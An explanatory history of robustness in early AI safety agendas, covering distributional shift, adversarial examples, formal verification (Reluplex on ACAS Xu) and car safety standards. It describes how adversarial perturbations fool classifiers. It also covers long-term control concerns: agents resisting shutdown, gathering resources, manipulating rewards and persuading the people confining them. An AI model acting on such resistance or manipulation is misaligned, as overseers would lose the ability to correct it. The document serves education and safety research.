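# Robustness in Early AI Safety Research Agendas, 2015 to 2021

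## The basic ideas of robustness and AI safety

In machine learning, a system is robust if it performs acceptably when its inputs or conditions differ from those in training, whether by chance or because an adversary changed them. For example, a driver-assistance system that can detect pedestrians in fog is robust to fog, but it may still misread a road sign that someone has put a sticker on. AI safety is the research field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm that their designers did not intend, though researchers define its scope differently. Robustness was prominent in the agendas that several groups published for the field between 2015 and 2021.

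### What a test measures

Suppose an engineer wants a program that reads handwritten digits. She does not write rules for telling a 3 from a 7. She collects some tens of thousands of labelled images and chooses a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. (In a neural network the weights sit in successive layers, each of which works on the output of the one before.) A loss function turns each of the model's answers into a number, low for a good answer and high for a bad one. Training then adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to bring down the average:

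average loss = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example N) / N

The adjustments follow the gradient, a list of how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight went up slightly.

The engineer wants low loss on the collected images only as a means to low loss on new ones. Statisticians therefore treat all the images, old and new, as draws from one probability distribution, and try to minimise the expected loss, which is the average loss over that distribution. Because the distribution is unknown, practitioners estimate the expected loss from the model's errors on examples held back from training, as the lecture notes *DS603 Lecture 1* (2025) explain. This estimate relies on an assumption stated in the textbook chapter *Generalization*, that training data and test data are drawn independently from identical distributions.

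Even where the assumption holds, the test result is an average. A model that misreads 84 of 10,000 test images has an error rate of 0.84%, but that figure doesn't show how serious those mistakes were or what else the model would get wrong. Testing also misses most rare faults. If a fault appears on one input in 100,000, a test of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of missing it, yet a system that handles a million inputs a day will make the error about ten times daily. Errors at that rate hardly matter when sorting holiday photographs, but they might in a braking system.

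Worst-case performance, by contrast, is how badly the model can do on any input within a stated set. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot explain the difference in terms of bounds. An engineer whose tests find n failing inputs knows that at least n exist. To guarantee security, she would need an upper bound on the number of failing inputs, which ordinary testing cannot provide.

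### Distributional shift

The assumption that a model will be used on data with the same distribution as its training data often fails. This difference between training data and the data a model meets in use is called distributional shift. *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial by Mądry and Kolter for machine-learning researchers, presented it as a limitation of the standard way of measuring performance, in which engineers count a model's mistakes on test data and then use the model on different data.

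A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 1% of daytime pictures and 30% of night pictures. If 99% of the training and test pictures come from daytime, the measured error is about 1.3%. If the same detector is then used on cars that drive half their hours at night, the error rises to 15.5% because the mix of cases has changed. The engineers could at least have found this problem by splitting their test results by time of day. But if the cars then go somewhere with snow, and the test set had no snow in it, the test results can't show how well the detector will work there.

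Such failures can also be silent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) noted that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones, yet are often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. A person who uses confidence scores to decide which transcriptions to check will therefore miss these errors.

### Adversarial examples

Distributional shift needs no ill will. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered or chosen on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The usual formal version concerns small alterations. Take an input x, a list of n numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, which the model classifies correctly. Add a change d, also a list of n numbers, subject to a limit e on every component:

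|dᵢ| ≤ e for every i from 1 to n

An altered input x + d is an adversarial example if its correct answer is the same as for x but the model now gives a different one. The perturbation set contains every change d within the allowed limit. This limit stands in for a looser idea, that a person would give both images the same label. Goodfellow and Papernot conceded that the sets in use were somewhat arbitrary, and that researchers kept them small because people can agree that such small changes don't alter anything important.

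A linear model is the simplest case that shows how tiny changes to an input can add up to a different answer. The model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "yes" if the total score is above zero. Suppose there are 1,000 input values, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can change each value by at most 0.01. To lower the score, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0. An example that scored 0.6, a "yes", now scores −0.4, a "no".

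Random changes of the same size have almost no effect on the score. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03. With 1,000 inputs, an attacker can therefore move the score about 30 times as far as random changes typically do. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and a colour photograph has hundreds of thousands of inputs. Testing with random noise is a poor way to look for adversarial examples for the same reason.

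Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. An exact search was too hard, so they used an approximate one, which succeeded on every image they tried in every network they studied. An average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, was enough to make AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label assorted photographs as ostriches. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% correctly under random noise that left them hardly readable, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

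Szegedy and colleagues also found that the examples transferred, meaning that changes built to fool one network could fool another. They split 60,000 training digits into halves and trained separate networks on each. Changes built against a network trained on the first half caused a 5.9% error rate in a network trained on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. This modest effect grew when they enlarged the changes by more than half, which raised the error rate to 43%, while the rate for noise was still only 2.7%. The weakness was therefore not an accident of one training run, and an attacker might be able to fool a model without access to it.

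Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this happens because deep networks behave too much like the linear model above. Earlier guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. In a linear model, the score can move by e × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight, so with many inputs it can change a lot even when e is tiny. If a deep network is nearly linear around each image, an attack that is designed for linear models and needs little computation should work on it too. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, rather than each weight as in training. It then moves every pixel by e in the direction that raises the loss, and one such step is enough to fool the network.

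The attack made a maxout network, whose ordinary error rate on digits was about 1%, misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. The limit e was 0.25, a quarter of the way from white to black, so the changes were visible but the digits were still easy to read. A far smaller change was enough for photographs. In an example that became famous, changing each pixel by 0.007 led a network to classify a panda as a "gibbon" with high confidence. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) later used this example to introduce the subject to a wider public.

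Goodfellow and colleagues then tried adversarial training as a remedy, training the network on freshly attacked images as well as clean ones. The error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size, as a control, left the error at 86% or more, as expected from the linear model. Pooling the votes of twelve networks hardly helped either. However, the 17.9% measures resistance to only one quick attack, and Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that a model that withstands it may still fail against a slower, more thorough search. When the retrained network did err, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

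The linear explanation has held up less well than the attack it inspired. It assumes that the network is linear around the image, but a network of the common kind is exactly linear only within each of many separate regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of these regions, and that the attack's directions tended to cross them more densely than random directions did. This is evidence against the assumption taken literally. It may be weaker evidence against the underlying arithmetic, since small changes to the image could still add up in much the same way if neighbouring regions have similar slopes. The worked example is exact for a truly linear model, but for a deep network it is more an aid to intuition than a settled account of the cause.

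Another experiment from 2014 links adversarial examples to distributional shift. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a maxout network that classified digits 10,000 images of random noise, which no attacker had tuned. In 98% of cases the network gave some digit a probability above one half, and its average confidence in those answers was 92.8%. It had no reliable behaviour outside the narrow range of inputs that resembled its training data.

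Adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift are still different problems. Researchers usually report adversarial robustness as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under attack. This figure reflects the worst case among small changes to each image, but it averages over images from the same distribution as the training data. A digit classifier could resist every change of up to 0.25 per pixel and still fail on digits written in another country's style.

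### Agents and rewards

The examples so far concern classifiers, which only give answers, but much of the safety literature is about agents, which are programs that act. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. It picks actions using a rule called its policy, which learning adjusts to raise the total reward over time. Nobody labels the correct action at each step. A chess program might get a reward only at the end of the game and have to learn from many games which moves led to that result. An agent also has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict well.

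An agent's errors are actions with consequences. Its actions also affect which situations it meets next, so one mistake can lead it into states that its training never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. A second difference is that the agent's reward may leave out something the designer cares about. Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. If the robot knocks over a vase because its reward covers only cleaning, the objective is at fault, and perfect learning would not fix the problem. If the robot has learned to clean offices properly but then uses the same methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous, the problem is a lack of robustness.

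### Accidents, attacks and misuse

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, covers only accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. A footnote distinguishes two kinds of deliberate harm. Security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, as when a criminal tries to fool a face recogniser. Abuse, or misuse, is the use of a system to carry out attacks, as when a criminal trains a program to break into websites.

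Robustness concerns both accidents and attacks. A car that misreads a stop sign because of low sun has had an accident, while one that misreads it because of a carefully designed sticker has been attacked. The error is the same and the remedies may overlap, but engineers need different evidence in each case. For accidents caused by low sun, they need to know how often such light occurs. Frequencies are little help against an attacker who looks for a weakness and exploits it every time. Misuse is less closely related to robustness because the system does what its operator wants, and making it more robust might only make it a more dependable weapon. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) included distributional shift among its five accident problems and listed security as a related topic. Other groups treated adversarial examples as part of AI safety itself.

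### The agendas by date

- **2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI alongside an open letter.
- **2016:** Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- **2017:** OpenAI, then a young research laboratory, presented adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem for the short term.
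- **2018:** DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance.
- **2021:** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set out a four-part agenda for machine-learning safety, with robustness as one of the parts.

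## Robustness in the 2015 Future of Life Institute research priorities

The earliest of these agendas came out of a private conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. According to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge University, the Future of Life Institute organised the conference with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for it. An open letter circulated among the participants, and the institute published it on 11 January. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

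The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, eventually drew over 8,000 signatures. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories included the three founders of DeepMind, the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Two graduate students who signed, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, later co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

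A list this long and varied is good evidence that the letter's general aim had wide support, but weak evidence of support for any particular line of research, because those appear only in an attached document. The press did not always distinguish the letter from the attachment. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), a report by the news agency AFP, listed autonomous weapons, liability for self-driving cars and loss of control among the letter's concerns, but all three come from the attachment.

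That attachment is *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tegmark is an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. They took comments from many others, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. In a later version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) vigorously contested some people's description of the agenda as "anti-AI".

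Musk soon gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and it set aside $6 million of that for a call for proposals, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. The institute listed the document's four kinds of robustness research as the call's computer-science topics. It later chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, according to its announcement *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

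### Short-term and long-term research

Russell and colleagues divided the research by the kind of system it concerns. Their short-term part deals with systems that existed or were close, such as automated vehicles and trading programs. It covers economics (which jobs machines will take over, and when), law and ethics (who is liable when a self-driving car crashes), and "computer science research for robust AI". The long-term part deals with systems that would learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. It covers only the four kinds of robustness research.

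"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" calls for short-term and long-term research to start at once. It argues that the long-term research is justified even if the chance of building the systems it concerns is merely non-negligible, just as a small chance of fire is reason enough to insure a house. It also notes that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. The insurance comparison is only partly convincing, because a policy pays out a known sum after a fire, whereas nobody in 2015 could tell whether research on systems that did not yet exist would apply to them once they did. The argument works better for research that would be useful whether or not it applied to those systems, as much of the agenda would be.

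The 2015 research priorities define "robust" very broadly. AI is robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed", and each way in which a system may fail to perform as desired corresponds to one of four areas of robustness research: verification, validity, security and control. Unfamiliar or hostile inputs are therefore only some of the possible causes of a robustness failure. An imaginary self-driving car, whose developers want it to stop for pedestrians, can show how the four areas differ.

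### Verification: "Did I build the system right?"

Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. The developers of a self-driving car might write a planning program that brakes whenever the perception software reports a person in the car's path, and then prove from the code that it always does so.

Russell and colleagues had precedents for formal verification. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, had checked it mathematically against a formal specification to rule out crashes and unsafe operations. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a programme called HACMS to build high-assurance software with formal methods. Russell and colleagues hoped that engineers could run AI on such verified software and also verify the AI's own design. If an agent consists of separate modules, such as one that predicts and one that chooses actions, engineers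 might prove properties of each module and combine the results. However, the theory needed to compare such designs did not exist.

A robot's designer knows only part of the environment the robot will operate in, whereas a programmer of ordinary software knows how the machine running it works. The designer can avoid modeling the environment by proving only that the robot acts correctly given the information it has. For a self-driving car, such a proof would cover the planner but would not show that the perception software notices every pedestrian.

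Perception software usually has to learn from data, which makes verification harder. Statistical learning theory offers what theorists call probably approximately correct bounds: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule will err on at most a share ε of new cases. In the simplest textbook version, a learner picks one rule from a list of H candidates, and the rule fits every training example. The guarantee holds if the number of examples, m, satisfies

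m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A small network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible versions, so ln H is about 22 million. To keep the error to at most 1%, the developers would need about 2.2 billion labelled examples. This bound is crude and finer ones exist, but Russell and colleagues considered the required sample sizes prohibitive. They also noted that the bounds mostly assume somewhat unrealistic settings, such as examples drawn independently from a single distribution.

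Some researchers had already worked on verifying neural networks, and DeepMind later extended this work considerably. Others had proposed partial programs, in which a designer fixes the structure of the behaviour and the agent learns the rest. Russell and colleagues still thought much work remained before anyone could be confident that a learning agent would meet its design criteria in realistic conditions.

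For more capable systems, Russell and colleagues mainly added the problem of programs that rewrite themselves. Suppose an agent will hand over control to an improved successor only if it can prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. If both reason within the same formal system, the agent has to prove that its own system is sound, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent, sufficiently powerful system. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could get around this.

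The institute's longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, suggests that formal verification might be too expensive for the teams closest to building very capable AI, in which case better software-engineering standards could matter more. Its contributors also wanted to know which bugs would be most dangerous, such as those that ordinary testing misses because they appear only when a program runs for longer or at a larger scale.

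### Validity: "Did I build the right system?"

A proof about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For the car, φ might be that the perception software reports every person in time and the brakes work, and ψ might be that the car always stops before reaching anyone. Russell and colleagues pointed out two ways an agent with such a proof can still go wrong.

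The first way a verified system can fail is that the assumption φ is false. For example, a car's cameras might miss a man in a white coat on a snowy evening, and the car might hit him. The proof is still correct, but it does not apply. This is the part of validity closest to distributional shift.

The second is that the agent satisfies ψ and people still dislike what it does. Russell and colleagues give an example from Russell's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor. The floor and the dirt are familiar, so this is not a robustness failure in the later machine-learning sense.

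The two can also combine when a requirement is harmless only as long as the assumptions hold. For example, a rule against crossing the centre line causes no trouble while the lane is clear. But if a tree falls across the lane, a car that follows the rule will block the road, even for an ambulance.

Verification cannot settle whether ψ is the right requirement, because notions such as "beneficial" have no separate formal definition to check it against. Russell and colleagues added that a standard of good behaviour must also be practical to compute. A self-driving car with half a second to brake cannot use an ethical rule that takes a minute to apply, so its designers may have to settle for a simpler one.

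*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* discusses learning mainly in its long-term section on validity. That section raises the question of how a machine's learned versions of human concepts would carry over to "radically new contexts", and notes that little work existed on it. It also describes guarantees for machine learning as a topic already highlighted under short-term validity, although that passage appears under verification. This small slip suggests that the boundary between validity and verification was not very firm.

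"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also argues that people probably could not write down everything they care about for an agent acting across many domains. Even encoding the law literally was beyond the methods of the time, and it would work badly because lawmakers rely on people to interpret the law case by case. In reinforcement learning, a sophisticated agent may also learn to manipulate its reward signal. One proposed remedy was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from what they do. Later researchers used the term "alignment" for much of this.

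### Security: preventing manipulation

Russell and colleagues defined security as the prevention of "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties". The contents list of *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* has a narrower question, "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" Both wordings cover a criminal who breaks into a self-driving car's braking software over a wireless link. Only the first covers someone who manipulates the car by putting a sticker on a stop sign, since that person never gains access to the car's software.

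The examples in the priorities document are nearly all of the first sort. DARPA's SAFE programme aimed to build hardware and software that would together protect a computer's memory and stop faults from spreading. Such protection could greatly reduce flaws like Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read private data from web servers. It would not help with the sticker, because the car's computer would be working as designed.

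This part treats machine learning mostly as a tool for detecting intruders, analysing malicious software or finding weaknesses in code. Russell and colleagues expected attackers to use it too. They also wanted methods for networked AI systems to decide which other systems to trust. None of this concerns how an attacker might fool a trained model through its inputs.

In the long term, the threat might come from the AI itself. If validity and control remained unsolved, researchers might need "containers", closed environments that limit what an untrusted system can affect. The longer survey covers containment in much more detail. It proposes alarms for unexpected use of memory or communication channels, and training to help researchers resist persuasion by a confined system.

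### Control: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

Control concerns what people can do once a faulty system is running. Russell and colleagues mainly had vehicles and weapons in mind, and distinguished a human "in the loop", who usually has to approve an action, from one "on the loop", who watches and can step in. They thought automated vehicles were a good setting for studying how a machine and a person should hand control to each other. If the imaginary car meets fog that its cameras can't handle, it has to detect the problem early enough for a driver who may be looking at a phone to take over. This stretches the meaning of "robust" further, because a driver who can take over makes the whole arrangement safer without improving the car's software.

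The short-term passage on control does not discuss learning. The long-term passage argues that a system that selects the actions most likely to complete its task will tend to avoid being switched off, because it cannot complete the task while off. It may also gather resources, because they are useful for almost any task. Russell and colleagues used the term "corrigible" for systems that do not resist shutdown or correction, and considered research on them tractable.

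"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also suggested studying agents that heavily discount the future. If each step of delay halves the value of a reward, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.1% of an immediate one, and an agent has little reason to spend those ten steps accumulating resources. Such an agent would also be bad at any task that needs patience. The paper quoted a 2008–09 expert panel on the more extreme possibility of rapid self-improvement. The panel was sceptical overall but still favoured more research.

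### Changed data and adversarial inputs

The priorities document has "robust" in its title but says very little about either subject. Changed data comes up in the remark that φ may be false, in the criticism of learning theory's assumptions and in the passage on new contexts. Russell and colleagues proposed no way to measure how a model's performance falls when conditions change. They came closest to a remedy in the section on control, where they called for research on recognising when a person should take over. Amodei and colleagues, who made changed data one of their main problems the following year, noted that the document discussed accidents only briefly.

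The document does not mention adversarial examples, and none of the 95 works in its reference list is about them. Szegedy and colleagues had described them in 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues had published a fast method for generating them only weeks before the letter. The authors may have left them out because they were thinking of agents made of distinct modules, about which engineers could prove things, whereas adversarial examples were a discovery about trained networks.

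The longer *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* cites Szegedy and colleagues once, in a list of questions about agent designs under long-term control. The survey asks how the "discontinuity/instability" of deep learning might affect agents trained by reinforcement learning. It suggests testing a safeguard in which an agent needs at least two distinct perspectives on a situation before it decides what it is looking at. If the two perspectives come from similar networks, the safeguard is probably weak, since adversarial examples can transfer between them. A camera and a radar might do better, because an attacker would have to fool both.

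## What safety engineers meant by robust machine learning

Russell and colleagues took terms such as "verification" from engineers who build systems that must almost never fail. In 2016 and 2017, several researchers asked what machine learning would need to meet those engineers' standards. They treated robustness as one of several means to safety and wanted stronger evidence of it than an ordinary test score.

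### Risk and uncertainty

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, thought that machine learning had no precise definition of safety. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) took one from general work on engineering, which defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome is harmful only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so a blurred video frame does not count. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty means that nobody knows the probabilities because people lack information they could in principle obtain. An insurer mainly faces risk when it has records of 10,000 house fires, but mainly epistemic uncertainty when it insures a new type of rocket.

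Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, developed the argument with examples from surgical robots, cars and loans. Both papers start from the expected loss of a model h, which machine-learning researchers also call its risk:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, Y is the right answer, L is the loss function, and E is the average over the whole distribution. Training instead minimises the average loss over a set of examples, which comes close to R(h) only if there are enough examples and they come from the right distribution. Engineers may be unable to find out which distribution their examples came from. Even a representative sample can contain no examples from rare regions, and the model's answers there then depend on the learning method's built-in biases. The usual loss functions also measure the gap between the model's answer and the right one, which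 may have little to do with how badly someone gets hurt.

A further problem arises when there are few cases. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two diagnostic models. Model A causes every patient a loss of 1 unit, an unnecessary blood test. Model B causes no loss to 999 patients in 1,000 and a loss of 1,000 units, a missed cancer, to the remaining one. Both have an average loss of 1, so a procedure that minimises the average ranks them equally, although the worst loss is 1 for A and 1,000 for B. By Varshney's definition, A may have no safety problem, because a blood test probably falls below the threshold for harm.

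A trial on 500 patients would probably miss the rare case and make B look perfect, so the hospital might not discover that the averages are equal. Varshney made a similar point about models that serve only a few patients, for whom the maximum error matters more than the average.

He concluded that minimising average loss is enough for choosing which news story to put at the top of a web page, where the harm is trivial and there are billions of clicks. It is not enough for medical diagnosis, loan approval or prison sentencing, because the harm can be serious, cases are few and the data are doubtful. This division seems too neat. Varshney and Alemzadeh did not regard showing someone advertisements for worse-paid jobs as a safety issue, because the harm was delayed and hypothetical, but an algorithm that did so to millions of people could do a lot of damage.

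### Four strategies from other fields

Engineers in other fields have four broad strategies for safety, and Varshney looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when an airship is built without hydrogen. In machine learning, the hazard may be a pattern in the training data that will not last. The remedy is a model that people can read, or one that uses only factors that cause the outcome. An IBM team found such a pattern while building a model to predict which employees would resign. Some employees had joined when IBM bought their companies, under contracts that required them to stay for a fixed time. These contracts predicted behaviour well in the old data but would not in future, and the team noticed this because it had insisted on readable rules. Explaining an opaque model afterwards does not count as inherently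 safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions. Readable models may be less accurate on standard tests.

Safety reserves are the spare strength that engineers build into a structure. A bridge that can bear 30 tonnes but has to carry only 10 has a safety factor of 3 and a safety margin of 20 tonnes. For a model, let θ stand for whatever is unknown about the conditions of use, and R*(θ) for the lowest risk that any model could achieve if its designers knew θ. The designers then choose h to keep one of these small:

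factor = the largest value, over all θ, of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

margin = the largest value, over all θ, of R(h, θ) − R*(θ)

Suppose the best achievable error is 1% by day and 10% at night, and a model errs on 3% and 14%. The safety factor, the largest ratio of the model's error to the best achievable error, is 3 and comes from daytime. The safety margin, the largest difference between the two, is 4 percentage points and comes from night. Designers who use the factor would therefore fix daytime errors first, and those who use the margin would start with night errors. Of the safety strategies, reserves are the closest to adversarial training, which also prepares a model for the worst case in a set. Someone has to choose the set of conditions, though, and a model with ample reserves against darkness may have none against snow. Varshney and Alemzadeh also applied the idea to fairness, limiting the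 expected harm to a protected group to 5/4 of the harm to everyone else.

A system that fails safely does no harm when it stops working, like an electrical circuit with a fuse. A classifier can do something similar by refusing to answer when its confidence is low and passing the case to a person. Confidence usually depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between two answers. That works where training examples are plentiful, but elsewhere the boundary's position is little more than a guess. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier was highly confident about random noise, so it would rarely have refused to classify it. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommended that people always examine rare combinations of features, such as an Australian employee who had gone 17 years without promotion. Human review is too slow for a braking decision that is due in milliseconds, so the system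 itself has to stop in a reasonable way, which may be hard on a motorway.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's main function, such as audits, training and posted warnings. For machine learning, Varshney suggested using software that warns non-specialists about mistakes in setting up their data, and releasing data so that outsiders can check it.

### Proofs about learned systems

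None of these strategies includes a method for showing that a system is safe enough. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), three researchers at Berkeley and Stanford, looked for one in formal verification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, their revision of a paper first published in July 2016, describes a verifier as a program with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ the system should have. The program outputs yes or no, and usually gives a counterexample with a "no".

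For a self-driving car, all three inputs are hard to supply. Nobody can list every variable that matters in rush-hour traffic. Engineers often handle unknowns by letting the environment do anything they have not ruled out, but if other cars may do anything, the verifier will report many crashes that would never happen. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian to use as Φ. The system is also hard to model, since it may contain a network with thousands of parameters that keeps changing as it learns. Seshia and colleagues thought that even with all three inputs, the general problem was probably undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could settle every case.

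They mainly suggested specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of the learned component. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to state without defining a pedestrian. The verifier would work out what the car has to assume about its surroundings for the property to hold, and the car would check those assumptions as it drove. If one failed, a simple backup program that engineers had already verified could take over. The proof would still depend on perception software that detects every object.

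### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford (2017) chose a case in which these difficulties are unusually small. They studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's developers feared that its table of advice, at over 2 gigabytes, was too large for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total.

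Each network receives five numbers: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice, which has five possible values, and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers.

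Each hidden unit computes ReLU(x) = max(0, x), so it passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If the set of units passing numbers on were fixed, the network would be linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, could check the property. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex lets units temporarily violate the ReLU rule and repairs the violations one by one. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the state of the rest.

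To prove a property, the program looks for an input that violates it. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Holds for 41; 4 searches ran out of time |
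| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all |
| Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Holds |
| Intruder far away (two versions) | "Clear of conflict" | 1 each | Both hold |
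| Intruder near, previous advice weak right | Strong left | 1 | Holds |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Search ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Fails |

The 35 failures were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and Katz and colleagues decided this was acceptable, so the property they had written was at fault. The failure in the last row was a real error that simulations had also revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

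The team also checked one network for adversarial examples near five inputs. For three, it proved that no change of up to 0.1 in each input value would alter the network's advice. For the other two, it found changes of up to 0.05 that altered the advice, but proved that no change of up to 0.025 would. Goodfellow and Papernot had argued that ordinary testing cannot provide guarantees like these.

The proofs are limited in scope. The property about an approaching intruder, for example, applies only at distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and at high speeds. The properties concern the advice, and Katz and colleagues left proving that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision to future work. Their software also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so they could not guarantee that every result was sound, even though they checked rounding errors.

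The greatest limit was network size. The proofs for 41 networks in the first row took about 110 hours of computing, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) again identified the exponential growth in cases as the main obstacle. DeepMind later used interval bounds, which are looser but need much less computation. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the original method for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. ACAS Xu was also a favourable case because it had only five inputs and an existing table to compare the networks with, whereas a pedestrian detector has hundreds of thousands of inputs and no such table.

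### What the car safety standard took for granted

The missing specification was a practical problem for carmakers because their safety standard, ISO 26262, required one. The standard grades hazards from A to D, with the strictest requirements for D, and its software part sets out how developers should design and test programs. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined how the standard would apply if some of those programs were learned from data.

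The standard assumed that developers fully specify what each component should do and check each stage of the design against that specification. A learned component has a training set instead, and no set of pictures covers every pedestrian. A full specification may be impossible, since people also recognise pedestrians partly from examples. Salay and colleagues recommended relaxing the requirement for a full specification in such tasks and using partial specifications where possible. For instance, if pedestrians are always less than 9 feet tall, software can reject any taller object classified as a pedestrian.

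ISO 26262 also assumed that a system consists of stable parts that people can examine separately. Some researchers had trained a single network to turn raw camera images into steering commands, with no separate parts for finding the lane or planning a path. Any parts that emerge inside such a network can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain it on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues therefore wanted the standard to allow learning only within individual components.

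Of the 34 prescribed techniques that apply to individual components, about 40% made sense only for handwritten code, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Others also worked for learned components, such as deliberately introducing faults to see what happens. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should state the purpose of each technique, so that developers could find an equivalent. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through the software requirements one by one and still described the understanding of safe machine learning as in its infancy.

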